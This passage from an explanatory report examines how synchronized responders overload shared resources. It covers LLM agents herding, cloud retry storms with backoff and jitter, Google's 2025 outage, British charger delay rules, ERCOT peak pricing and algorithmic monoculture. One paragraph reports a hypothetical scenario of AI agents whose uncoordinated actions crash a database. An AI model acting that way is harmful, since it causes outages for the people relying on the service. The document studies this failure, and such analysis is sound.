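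Models that reasoned before answering herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human value. Models that scored higher on general capability tests also herded less, so current models may herd less than most of the 13. The comparison with humans is approximate because people in Music Lab listened to songs and chose what to download, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human values as a qualitative benchmark.

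These results seem to contradict the test by Hansen and Lee in the first section, in which language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals did. A plausible reason is that the agents in that test had private evidence about a correct answer, while the song agents had only the musical taste their prompt assigned. An agent choosing between two similar servers also has little private evidence, so it is more like the song agents. But a request to a crowded server can fail, whereas a song stays available however many agents recommend it. The song experiment therefore doesn't show whether such failures would make agents stop following the crowd.

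## Cloud services: random retry delays and old load reports

The language-model agents in the server experiment crowded onto a server that had just recovered. Ordinary software has long caused the same problem in cloud services, so engineers there have had years to try remedies. Most responders in this section are clients, which are simple programs that send requests to a server and follow a fixed rule when a request fails.

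### How retries keep a service down

A client that gets no answer usually sends its request again. If failures are rare, the second attempt will probably succeed and adds little load. But *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes up more of the server's time to improve its own chances. If the server is failing because it is overloaded, every retry makes the overload worse.

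Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 800. A brief fault makes every request fail, and each client tries three times, so the server now receives up to 2,400 requests per second. Many requests wait so long that clients give up and try again, and the server spends much of its time answering requests that clients have already abandoned. The overload can therefore outlast the fault. Amazon Web Services' *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) calls this a retry storm and warns that it can end in a complete system failure.

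Retries also multiply when services call one another. In Amazon's example, a request passes through five layers of services, and the last layer queries a database. If each layer tries three times, the load on a failing database rises by a factor of $3^5 = 243$. Amazon therefore usually lets only one layer retry.

Clients can become synchronized even without a shared failure. In *Jitter*, the Amazon engineer Brooker (2015) cites simulations by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which systems communicating over a network gradually synchronized. Floyd and Jacobson fixed this by adding randomness, which broke the loop that caused the synchronization.

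### Waiting longer, and at random

The standard first remedy is exponential backoff, in which a client doubles its waiting time after every failure, up to a cap. After failure number $k$, counting from zero, it waits

$$w_k = \min(\text{cap},\ \text{base}\cdot 2^k)$$

This lowers the number of requests per second, but clients that failed together still retry at the same time. Engineers therefore add a random component, called jitter, to the waiting time. With full jitter, each client waits a random time between 0 and $w_k$.

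Suppose 100 clients fail at the same moment. The server recovers at once, accepts ten requests per second and rejects the rest. The base delay is 10 seconds and the cap is 40. Without jitter, all 100 clients retry after 10 seconds, the server accepts ten, and the other 90 retry together 20 seconds later. The last ten get through after nearly six minutes, and the server is idle for almost all of that time. With full jitter, about ten clients retry in each of the first ten seconds. The number varies from second to second, so the server still rejects about a dozen clients in total, and each of them retries after a random delay of up to 20 seconds.

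| Method | Requests sent after the failure | Average wait | Last client succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff without jitter | 550 | 172 s | after 350 s |
| Backoff with full jitter | about 114 | about 6 s | usually within 30 s |
| Coordinated maximum | 100 | about 5 s | after 10 s |

The first window of 10 seconds happens to suit 100 clients. With 400 clients, the server would reject most of them at first, but the later, longer windows would spread them out more. Backoff thus adjusts the average request rate without anyone having to know how many clients are waiting, while jitter makes the requests less correlated.

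Tests on a real job queue also favour backoff. *Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems*, from the university-based Cooperative Computing Lab, reports how many jobs clients submitted under different retry rules. Throughput fell to zero after about 400 clients with a fixed retry rule, but stayed fairly stable with exponential backoff, although lower than under light load.

The best-known simulation of jitter, in Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015), models many clients trying to update the same record, where a client has to start again if another one gets there first. Backoff without jitter did so badly that Brooker left it off the comparison charts, according to TianPan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026). The formulas below for the remaining three variants of jitter follow Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*, and the comparison follows the cloud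 company Vercel.

| Variant | Waiting time | Total requests | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full jitter | random between 0 and $w_k$ | fewest | between the other two |
| Equal jitter | half of $w_k$, plus a random time up to the same length | slightly more than full jitter | longest |
| Decorrelated jitter | random between the base and three times the previous wait, up to the cap | most | shortest |

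Full jitter did best on a measure that combines server load and completion time, but such a measure depends on how many seconds of waiting one saved request is worth. PyPI's *Backoff Simulator*, an independent version of the simulation, lets users set this value because the best variant may differ between uses. Vercel points out that once decorrelated jitter's random times consistently exceed the cap, every client waits for exactly the cap, which synchronizes the clients again.

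These methods lose efficiency by making clients wait. AWS's *Retry with backoff pattern* warns that backoff can make end users wait longer. In the example with 100 clients, jitter shortens the wait for nearly everyone compared with plain backoff, but an unlucky client may wait almost 30 seconds when a coordinator could have served it within ten. After a fault that affected only one client, there are no competing retries to avoid, so any delay beyond the fault itself is wasted.

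Many programs run scheduled jobs at the start of a minute or just after midnight, which creates short peaks that averages over longer periods hide. Spreading these jobs out can reduce the server capacity needed for the same amount of work, as Amazon's engineers found when they did this with clients. Amazon gives each machine a fixed offset for its scheduled jobs instead of drawing a new one every time. Any jobs that collide therefore do so in a regular pattern, which makes the cause easier to find.

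### Overload that lasts

Random delays help only if the server will soon have room for the requests. In a later essay, *What is Backoff For?*, Brooker (2022) regrets having made jitter popular without explaining its limits. He gives the example of a website with a million customers who each visit about once a day. When some of them back off, the others do not know it and keep arriving at the same rate, so during a long overload the delayed requests only add to later ones. They also form a hidden queue that the server has to work through, which can postpone recovery.

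Backoff reduces total load when a small fleet of workers each wait for one request to finish before sending the next. A worker that waits 20 seconds before retrying sends nothing else during that time. In Brooker's simulations of a long overload, backoff was very effective at reducing the extra load from retries with a limited number of sequential clients, but had almost no effect with a very large number of clients.

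For long overloads, Amazon limits retries with a token bucket. A client may retry freely while it has tokens left, and only at a fixed rate once they run out. This changes the average load but does not reduce correlation, so Brooker recommends combining it with backoff and jitter. The loss in efficiency is that some requests fail when another attempt might have succeeded.

### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

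On 12 June 2025, Google's cloud services failed around the world. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes two coordination failures, one when the outage began and one during the recovery.

Google's Service Control program checks every incoming request against policies such as usage quotas. Each region runs its own copy of the program, with its own database. On 29 May, Google added a quota check to the program and released it region by region as a precaution. But the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed yet, so the staged release could not reveal the fault in the code.

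At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copy quota policies to all regions within seconds, because a customer's quota applies worldwide. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. The regional copies offered no protection because they all ran the same program on the same data.

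Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had switched off the faulty check everywhere, and the smaller regions began to recover. But in some larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control lacked randomized exponential backoff, so they all read from the same database table at once and overloaded it. In the worst region, us-central1, Service Control took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, as the engineers slowed down the restarts and sent some traffic to other databases. If Google counts this time from the first crash, about two hours of it came after the engineers had switched off the faulty check. Some Google products that depend on Service Control took even longer to recover.

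Google promised to audit its systems for randomized backoff and to spread globally copied data in stages, with enough time between stages to detect problems. It will also keep new features in critical programs off by default. If a policy check fails, Service Control should let requests through instead of blocking them, so some customers could presumably exceed their quotas for a while.

Staged rollout is a form of staggered information, with computer regions as the receivers. Suppose a company has ten equal regions and updates one per hour. A change that causes crashes within minutes affects only a tenth of the service. But a useful change reaches the average region four and a half hours late, and the regions apply different rules during the rollout. That is tolerable for a new quota but not for an urgent repair. Google relied on quickly switching off the faulty check in all regions, so it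 probably needs a fast route for emergencies. A mistake sent by that route would again reach every region at once.

Three of the long outages in Google's public records for 2026 were more limited in reach. An external power disruption at a data centre in the London region on 20 October caused an outage of 6 hours and 8 minutes, a cooling failure at a site in the Netherlands in July caused one of 12 hours and 28 minutes, and an outage in one American region in August lasted 1 hour and 45 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). The London and Dutch outages began with physical faults at individual sites, not with a change that reached every region.

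### Choosing a server from an old report

Retry rules determine when a client sends a request, but large services must also decide which server receives it. Brooker (2012) explains that constantly sharing exact load figures takes a lot of resources, so designers may use a stored copy that is refreshed periodically. Every sender then sees the same servers as idle and sends its requests to them.

*How Useful is Old Information?* (Mitzenmacher, 2000) analyses this problem mathematically and in simulations. Jobs arrive at random times and join the queue of one of $n$ servers. Jobs take one unit of time on average, and the servers are busy a fraction $\lambda$ of the time. A job can pick a server at random, sample $d$ servers at random and join the one with the shortest reported queue, or join the shortest reported queue among all $n$.

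If the reports are up to date, sampling just two servers already helps enormously. Let $s_k$ be the share of servers with at least $k$ jobs. When a large system is in balance, jobs join servers that already have at least $k$ jobs as often as jobs leave servers that have more than $k$. With two samples, a new job joins such a server only if both sampled servers have at least $k$ jobs, so

$$s_{k+1} = \lambda s_k^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_k = \lambda^{2^k-1}$$

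With a single random choice, the share of servers with at least $k$ jobs, $s_k$, is $\lambda^k$, where $\lambda$ is the load. At 90% load, 59% of servers have five or more jobs, compared with 4% under two samples. Researchers call the improvement exponential because, with two samples, the exponent of $\lambda$ grows exponentially with $k$.

This advantage shrinks as reports age. The table shows the average time a job spends waiting and being processed at 90% load. The random column and the first row follow from the formulas, and the other values come from Mitzenmacher's simulations of 100 servers, which assigned every job using load reports of exactly the stated age.

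| Age of the load report | Random server | Better of two samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 |

Sending each job to the server with the shortest reported queue works best when the reports are current. At high load, though, it did worse than choosing a server at random once the reports were even slightly old. Suppose ten of the 100 servers appear idle, and about 90 jobs arrive in the one unit of time before the next report. If all the jobs go to those ten servers, each receives about nine but can finish only about one before the next report.

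Sampling limits the rush because a server can only receive jobs that sample it. A job that samples two servers has a $1-0.9^2 = 19\%$ chance of finding at least one of the ten that look idle, so each of those ten receives 1.7 jobs on average. With three samples, each receives 2.4, and with a purely random choice, 0.9. In general, if each job samples $d$ servers, no server can receive more than $d$ times its fair share on average. A larger sample makes better use of a fresh report but causes a larger rush when the report is old.

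The best number of servers for a job to compare therefore falls as load reports age. When reports are current, a job should compare all the servers. Over a wide range of ages, comparing two randomly chosen servers works better than comparing three or all of them, and when reports are very old, it is best to pick one server at random. Mitzenmacher found similar behaviour with only eight servers, but he assumed a specific random distribution of job lengths and notes that load balancing can behave quite differently when a few jobs are extremely long.

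In calm periods, sampling two servers places jobs slightly worse than using a full, current list would. At 50% load with fresh reports, the formula gives an average of 1.27 units of time per job, compared with 2 for a random choice. No method could average less than 1, so a full list would save at most about a quarter of a job's length.

Mitzenmacher also tested staggered information by giving each job a load report of random age. All the sampling strategies and the shortest-queue rule did much better than when every report was equally old, even though the average age was the same. This agrees with the toy model of batteries that react at different times. Part of the gain came from jobs that happened to receive very fresh reports, since a wide spread of ages helped far more than a narrow one.

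A central dispatcher can do better still if it adds each job it assigns to its own copy of the load report. A server that has just received several jobs then no longer appears idle in that copy, though the copy doesn't yet show which jobs have finished. The web system TranSend used essentially this method to stop rapid oscillations in its queues. The method requires all jobs to pass through one place or share one list, so sampling two servers is simpler for separate clients.

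Separate clients also have to be willing to sample queues. When reports were one unit old and 1% of jobs went to the shortest reported queue instead, those jobs took 2.2 units on average, against 3.2 for the others. When reports were ten units old and a quarter of jobs skipped sampling, those jobs took 10.9 units, against 8.2 for the others, and the average for all jobs rose from 6.7 to 8.9. Skipping sampling shortens a client's own jobs when reports are fairly fresh and few others do it, but when reports are old it soon delays the jobs of the clients who skip it most.

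### AI agents as a source of synchronized requests

Warnings about AI agents in cloud operations are so far mostly opinion. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at Cisco, imagines three agents that respond to a slow database. One adds capacity, another removes what looks like excess capacity, and a third sends more traffic to the database, which fails two minutes later. He also describes agents that push work back and forth between two queues. The scenario is plausible, but he offers no measurements. The three real outages he cites, at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare in 2025, came from conventional automation. He proposes better monitoring of how systems interact, which his own division works on.

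A post on the engineering blog TianPan.co describes a more ordinary risk in programs that call language models over the internet. Providers reject requests above a set rate and can tell the client how long to wait. If many workers receive the same waiting time and follow it exactly, they all retry at once, so the post recommends adding a random delay to that time. Most official client libraries already add such a delay, called jitter, but development teams often add a simple retry loop of their own, which can synchronize the requests again. The post offers practical advice and does not show how often such collisions happen.

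The San Francisco blackout and the server experiment provide measurements of AI-driven responders making requests together, but there are no measurements of retry storms in a commercial cloud. The server experiment did not test retry delays because its agents could send only one request per round.

An AI agent may also decide to repeat a failed step with no indication that the software beneath it has already retried. In ordinary services, two layers that each retry twice can turn one request into nine, according to TianPan.co. Jitter in the client library would spread those nine requests over time but not reduce their number. Reducing it would require the agent and the library to share a limit on retries.

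## Great Britain's car chargers: random start times

The law in Great Britain requires car chargers to wait a random time before they start, much as cloud clients do before they retry. Simple automatic controls run most of the chargers, following a clock, a tariff or a company's schedule. A random delay of up to ten minutes makes their combined load rise gradually instead of in one step, but it doesn't lower the peak that follows.

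Drivers who plug in after work and charge right away start at different times. A cheap overnight rate removes this variation. If the rate begins at 23:30, drivers can save money by setting their chargers for exactly 23:30, and chargers that get the time from the internet may then start within the same second. Those still charging when the rate ends at 05:30 may also stop together. A company's smart schedule has the same effect if it starts every car in the first cheap minute.

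Power cuts can synchronize chargers too, because every charger with a waiting car may resume charging when the supply returns. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) gives this as its example of how simultaneous switching could make the grid unstable.

### The random-delay rule

Regulation 11 of *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* requires a charger to wait a random time before it starts charging or changes its power. By default, the delay is at most 600 seconds, and the charger picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable over a communications network.

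Drawing a new random delay each time evens out drivers' waits in the long run. With a fixed delay, like the one Amazon gives each of its machines for scheduled jobs, the same driver would wait longest every night.

The rule covers home and workplace chargers sold since 30 June 2022. It does not cover public chargers, rapid chargers of 50 kW or more, or chargers sold before that date. According to the Department for Transport, a seller can face a penalty of up to £10,000 for each charger that breaks the regulations.

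The delay does not apply when the owner or another user has overridden it, when a smart meter or something else has already applied an equivalent delay, or when an outside company is directly controlling the charger to help the electricity system.

Another part of *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* may encourage chargers to start together. Unless a charger comes with an agreement to provide grid services, it must have preset charging hours outside the peak, which the regulations define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. A manufacturer could easily preset charging to start at 10 p.m., and many owners would probably keep that setting, though they can change or remove it.

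### The step and the peak

Suppose that one million chargers of 7 kW each are set to start at 23:30. Without a delay, 7 GW of demand arrives at once. The frequency then falls at a rate of

$$\left|\frac{df}{dt}\right| = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency of 50 Hz, $\Delta P$ is the sudden extra demand and $E$ is the energy stored in the rotating parts of power plants and other machines. If $E$ is 150 gigawatt-seconds (a value chosen for illustration), the frequency initially falls by about 1.2 Hz per second, which leaves reserves almost no time to react.

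With random delays, the same demand arrives over several minutes.

| Maximum delay | How the 7 GW arrives | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | all at once | 0 min |
| 10 minutes | 700 MW per minute | 5 min |
| 30 minutes | 233 MW per minute | 15 min |

Random start times make this rise only slightly uneven. With a maximum delay of ten minutes, an average of 100,000 chargers start each minute, with a standard deviation of 300 chargers, or about 2 MW. Assigning every charger an exact second would therefore make the rise hardly any smoother.

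The peak is a different matter, because charging usually takes hours. If $N$ chargers of power $p$ each run for a time $D$ and spread their starts evenly over a period $T$, the chargers running at any moment are those that started within the last $D$ hours. The highest total load is

$$P_{\max} = N\,p\,\min\left(1,\frac{D}{T}\right)$$

A random delay of up to ten minutes makes demand rise more gradually but does not lower the peak. If each car needs three hours of charging, all the chargers still run together from 23:40 to 02:30, drawing 7 GW. The start times would have to spread over more than three hours to lower the peak at all, and over six hours to halve it.

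For most drivers, the drawback is a wait of five minutes on average. A driver whose car needs three hours of charging in a six-hour cheap period pays nothing extra if it starts slightly late. A car that is still charging when the cheap rate ends may cost a little more to charge, since the delay also applies to stopping. On average, it would draw another 0.6 kWh at the day rate, adding about 12 pence if the two rates differ by 20 pence per kWh.

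BEAMA, a trade body for equipment manufacturers, asked the government in February 2026 to minimise the delays. Drivers may well think the charger is broken if it doesn't start when they plug in. But cutting the maximum delay to two minutes would shorten the average wait by only four minutes, while the load in the example would rise five times as fast, at 3.5 GW per minute.

### Overrides and outside control

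Overriding the delay for a single charging session does little harm, because drivers who need their cars soon plug in at different times and their cars do not start charging together. A permanent override is riskier. If a fifth of the million owners switched off the delay for good, 1.4 GW of demand would arrive at exactly 23:30, and the rest would follow at 560 MW per minute.

The government found that some companies had interpreted the 2021 rule as allowing this. In its December 2025 consultation document, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, the government calls the practice a "global override" and proposes to end it.

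The exemption for grid services lets chargers cut their load quickly when the grid suddenly runs short of power. With a random delay of up to ten minutes, they would deliver only a tenth of the cut in the first minute. But the exemption also lets one company switch many chargers with one command. A company that controlled 300,000 chargers of 7 kW each could add or remove 2.1 GW of load this way, so the grid would depend on the company to stagger its own instructions.

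It is also unclear whether this exemption applies to a company that moves charging mainly to buy cheaper electricity. The 2021 definition covers outside control that is "wholly or primarily for the benefit of the electricity system".

### The planned replacement

The government intends to replace the 2021 regulations with a set that also covers electric heating appliances and home batteries. The table compares the current delay rule with the draft of *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*.

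| | 2021 regulations | Draft 2026 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Default maximum | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Required capability | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Remote adjustment | by an unspecified party | by a load controller, a company that sends control signals to appliances |
| User's override | per session, but some companies read it as permanent | for one use, after which the delay returns |
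| Equivalent delay already applied | exempt | no express exemption |
| Outside control | exempt if mainly for the benefit of the electricity system | exempt whenever a load controller is in direct control |

Dropping the exemption for a delay already applied could make some drivers wait twice. Two independent delays of up to ten minutes each would average ten minutes in total, instead of five for a single delay. The double wait is probably unintentional, since the consultation document describes a maximum of ten minutes "in aggregate".

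The wider exemption for load controllers matters more, because it could cover most commercially scheduled charging. The government plans to regulate these companies separately, with licence conditions that require them to adjust delays without endangering the grid. Under decisions in a second document from the *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, licence applications would open in March 2027, and companies would need a licence from March 2028. If the new charger rules take effect in late 2026 as planned, the wider exemption will apply for more than a year without the licence conditions.

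All these dates depend on Parliament. Under the plan in the consultation document, ministers would lay the regulations before Parliament in the first half of 2026, and the charger rules would take effect six months after approval, probably in the last quarter of the year. The 2021 rule applies until then.

The document also recommends that an appliance that resumes by itself after a power cut should do so after a random delay. If a company normally controls the appliance, the appliance should also cancel its old schedule and wait for new instructions once communications return. An appliance that loses only its internet connection should carry on as before, so that a communications failure doesn't switch thousands of appliances at once. These recommendations would be voluntary at first, and the government hopes to make them binding from 2029.

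The existing rule has not been fully evaluated. The energy department (DESNZ) commissioned the *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* to examine how the regulations work in practice, and the law requires a published review by the end of June 2027. The Department for Transport expected the 2021 regulations to bring benefits of £300 million to £1.1 billion by 2050, at a cost to industry of £10 million to £260 million. Those estimates cover the whole package, including smart functions and cybersecurity, and do not give a separate value for the random delay.

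### Giving cars different hours

Lowering the peak requires some cars to charge at different hours. If the million cars in the example each need 21 kWh, the total is 21 GWh. Over a six-hour cheap period, the average load is 3.5 GW, and no schedule within that period can have a lower peak.

Charging half the cars from 23:30 to 02:30 and the other half from 02:30 to 05:30 keeps the load at 3.5 GW throughout. A longer random delay would not achieve this. Each car has to start by 02:30 to finish by 05:30. If the starts spread evenly between 23:30 and 02:30, the load climbs for three hours and still reaches 7 GW at 02:30, when the last cars start and the first are just finishing.

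The national grid doesn't need a coordinator to decide which cars charge first. If each charger tossed a coin to choose its half of the night, the two groups' loads would be almost equal, with a standard deviation of 3.5 MW. Chance matters more on a single street with 20 cars, where the larger group would average 11.8 cars and draw 82 kW. A coordinator could keep the load at 70 kW by splitting the cars evenly. If all 20 charged together, they would draw 140 kW.

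The evidence for new peaks is strongest for local networks, though most of it comes from simulations, such as Samende and colleagues' simulation of British homes. A ten-minute delay would hardly lower the night-time peak they found, since the cars would still charge during the same hours. The closest measured evidence so far that staggering helps comes from the field test in which operators released heat pumps at different times.

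Central control alone does not ensure that cars charge at different hours. In the British simulation, a scheduling company caused the new peak. A company that schedules charging to minimise wholesale cost has no reason to protect a street's cable unless someone imposes the cable's limit or pays the company to stay within it. The company also needs to know how much energy each car needs and when its driver will leave.

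With a flat cheap rate, a driver in the second group pays no more than one in the first but has to wait three hours longer, which matters if the driver has to leave unexpectedly at 3 a.m. With hourly prices, a later slot can also be more expensive. A difference of one penny per kWh would add 21 pence to a night's charging in this example. According to *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, drivers who charge at home typically save around £330 a year through smart charging, which is about 90 pence a day. They could therefore give up a few pence to lower the local peak and still keep most of the saving, especially if the company rotated the less attractive slots.

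### Large loads that avoid the same peak

Data centres, bitcoin mines and other large electricity users in Texas face a similar problem with much more money at stake. ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, divides the cost of transmission lines among large customers according to their consumption at the monthly peaks from June to September. If the total cost is $C$, customer $i$ pays

$$c_i = C\,\frac{x_i(t^*)}{S(t^*)}$$

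where $t^*$ is the peak interval, $x_i$ is the customer's own demand and $S$ is the demand of the whole system. In 2023, the total was about 5.72 billion dollars, or roughly 67,000 dollars for each megawatt-hour consumed at the peak. A data centre that drew 100 MW at the peaks would have paid about 6.7 million dollars, and one that had switched off in time would have paid nothing.

Customers therefore try to predict the peak and avoid it. But if enough of them shift their demand away from the expected interval, the peak moves too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, using demand and price data from ERCOT's peak day in 2023. They assumed 5,000 MW of flexible load, divided equally among 2 to 15 customers. Each customer could reduce its load to zero or raise it to a set limit, but its total energy use over the day had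 to stay the same. The simulated customers followed mathematical decision rules, not trained AI models.

Every 15 minutes, each customer revised its plan for the rest of the day. Under one rule, called best-response dynamics, it assumed the others would keep to their latest plans and chose the cheapest plan for itself. Under the other, called fictitious play, it averaged the plans the others had made so far and chose the cheapest response to that average. The table shows how the system's peak changed.

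| Each customer's limit | Reacting to the latest plans | Reacting to the average of past plans |
|---|---|---|
| 20% above its average load | up to 1.08% higher | 4.91% lower |
| 50% above | varied, at best 5.42% lower | 5.85% lower |
| 80% above | about 4.24% lower | 5.85% lower |
| Average of all cases | 2.15% lower | 5.53% lower |

The peak of about 85,000 MW could fall by no more than roughly 5.85%, even if all 5,000 MW of flexible load left the original peak interval, because the other customers' demand was fixed. Customers who reacted to the average achieved this maximum reduction in many cases without a coordinator assigning them hours, while those who reacted to the latest plans achieved less than 40% of it on average.

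When customers reacted to the latest plans, they all left the crowded interval and crowded the next one, much like the AI drivers who changed roads every morning. Reacting to the average of all plans so far slows this down, since after twenty rounds the newest plan makes up only a twentieth of the average. Averaging within each responder can thus have the same effect as staggering information across a group. In the toy model of the Belgian and Dutch batteries, the same equation describes a fleet with half its batteries one step late and a fleet in which every battery reacts to the average of the last two readings.

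Customers also need to be able to adjust in small steps. Suppose two customers can each run in either of two equally busy hours but cannot divide their demand. If both start in the same hour and both react, they both move to the other hour. If each can split its demand evenly between the hours, the load is even and neither gains by moving. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a version with hourly plans. When customers could only switch off completely for one to three hours, averaging and reacting to the latest plans led to similar peaks. When customers could also halve their load in the four busiest hours, averaging worked better. The number of customers made little difference when the total flexible load stayed the same.

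Whether the peak moves depends on the amount of flexible load. In a two-hour example, Zhang and colleagues show that the peak stays in the busier hour if the difference in other customers' demand between the two hours is at least as large as the total flexible demand. Flexible customers can then all avoid the busier hour safely. If flexible demand exceeds that difference, the peak can move, and there may be no stable set of plans. This helps explain why overnight car charging is harmless when there are few electric cars but creates a new peak when there are many.

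In practice, many customers cannot see each other's plans and rely on alerts from forecasting companies. One simulated alert ranked the eight most likely peak intervals based on the original demand. Customers switched off completely in the top two and partly in some of the others, which reduced the original peak but created new ones nearby. A second alert took into account how customers were expected to respond to the first. The peak fell most when some customers followed the first alert and others followed the second, just as warning only some of the AI drivers worked better than warning all or none. The best mix would presumably change with the amount of flexible load, so forecasters would need to know how many customers follow each alert.

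Zhang and colleagues suggest that grid operators publish smoothed probabilities of a peak, so that customers respond more like they do under the averaging rule. They did not simulate this signal, and the gains might be smaller in practice. Their simulation covers one day with identical customers and leaves out the cost of interrupting work. A bitcoin mine can stop at short notice, but a factory or a data centre with urgent jobs may lose far more from an interruption.

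The charge can also lower the peak without reducing what customers pay in total, since much of the charge covers existing lines. If all 5,000 MW of flexible load avoided the 2023 peaks, those customers would save about $335 million, which everyone else would have to pay. Zhang and colleagues warn that households, which are less able to shift their demand, could bear much of this cost.

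## Mixing different AI models on one limited resource

In the Texas simulation, the peak fell most when some customers followed one alert and the rest followed another. Running responders on different AI models is another way to make them react differently to the same event. Researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, and usually compare it to a field planted with a single crop variety, which one disease can destroy.

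Mixing models helps only if they choose different actions, and models from competing companies often choose the same one. Even when their choices differ, their total use of the resource still has to match the available capacity.

### When everyone adopts the better tool

When everyone relies on the same algorithm, one fault affects them all at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can also lower the average result when nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

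An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates and only one is good. A recruiter ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm does so 70%, 15% and 15% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
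| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm improves its own chance of hiring the good candidate by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, which leaves each with a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both had used their recruiters. The chance that one of them hires the good candidate falls from 88% to 85%.

The loss occurs when the first firm picks the wrong person. The other firm then finds the good candidate 70% of the time if it has a separate recruiter who makes a fresh judgement, but only 50% of the time if it uses the shared algorithm, because it takes the next person in the same ranking that put the wrong person first.

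Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of recruiter accuracy if the rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its runner-up. Second, a firm that chooses last must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but not all do. In one exception, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

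The harm occurs when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the recruiters. If it is much better, everyone should use it. The losses in the published examples are also small: about 4% with two firms, and an average result of 0.551 instead of 0.552 with three.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when each firm chooses the source of advice that suits it best, the firms together achieve at least half of the best possible total benefit. This holds for any number of firms and sources, as long as each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly and no candidate has a negative value. Kleinberg et al. call the result reassuring, but losing up to half of the possible benefit would be serious for a power grid.

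The hiring model also leaves out overload, the main problem in the other cases. A firm cannot hire someone who has already taken another job, so the two firms never overload a candidate. On a shared server or power line, all the responders can choose the same option at once, which does harm even if every model's assessment is correct. An overload can also have a negative value, which the upper limit does not allow for.

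### Seven agents and one limited resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested a mixture of models in a repeated game. In each round, seven agents decide whether to use a resource that has room for $C$ of them, where $C$ ranges from one to six. The agents run on six language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one model used twice. The models have 124 to 410 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models, because Johnson wanted to represent devices that run a model locally without a reliable internet connection.

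Each model reads how many agents requested the resource in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A program then adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to all numbers up to $C$. The sum $f$ is the model's forecast that there will be enough room. Each agent also has a disposition $d$ between 0 and 1, and it requests the resource with probability

$$p = d f + (1-d)(1-f)$$

An agent with $d=1$ follows the forecast, and one with $d=0$ does the opposite. Agents gain a point if they request the resource when there is enough room or hold back when there is not, and otherwise lose a point.

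Johnson compared five types of population.

| Population | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | Each requests independently with probability $C/N$ |
| Identical learners | All use the same model and adjust their dispositions |
| Different models | Each follows its own model's forecast, without learning |
| Different learners | Agents use different models and adjust their dispositions |
| Different learners with groups | Agents can also sense others and join those with similar dispositions |

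Johnson calculated the results for the coin tosses and the identical learners mathematically. For the other populations, he ran 500 rounds at each capacity with each of 20 random seeds, the starting points for the random choices.

In this experiment, diversity and learning increased overload when capacity was scarce and reduced it when capacity was ample. When there was room for fewer than half of the agents, those that decided by coin toss caused the least overload and the identical learners caused the most. The two populations of different learners also overloaded the resource heavily. With room for four or more agents, these two populations caused the least overload, and it came close to zero once capacity exceeded about 60% of the number of agents. The crossover came when capacity was about half the number of agents ($C/N = 0.5$), and Johnson found it in about the same place with 11 and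 15 agents.

Forming groups had the reverse effect, reducing overload when capacity was scarce and increasing it slightly when capacity was ample. Johnson reports the same reduction, 11.9 percentage points, for seven agents with two places and for fifteen agents with six, so one of these figures may be an error.

The explanation for the reduction is the size of the blocs that act together. The agents usually settled into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. If the members of a group always make the same choice, they fluctuate like one large responder, and their contribution to the variance grows with the square of their number. For three independent blocs, the sum is

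$$3^2+3^2+1^2=19$$

compared with $7^2=49$ if all seven act as one. Dividing 49 by each sum gives the effective number of independent responders from the first section, which is about 2.6 for the three blocs and 1 for the single herd. Seven separate coin tosses would count as 7. Groups therefore limit how large a herd can become but still leave the agents far from independent.

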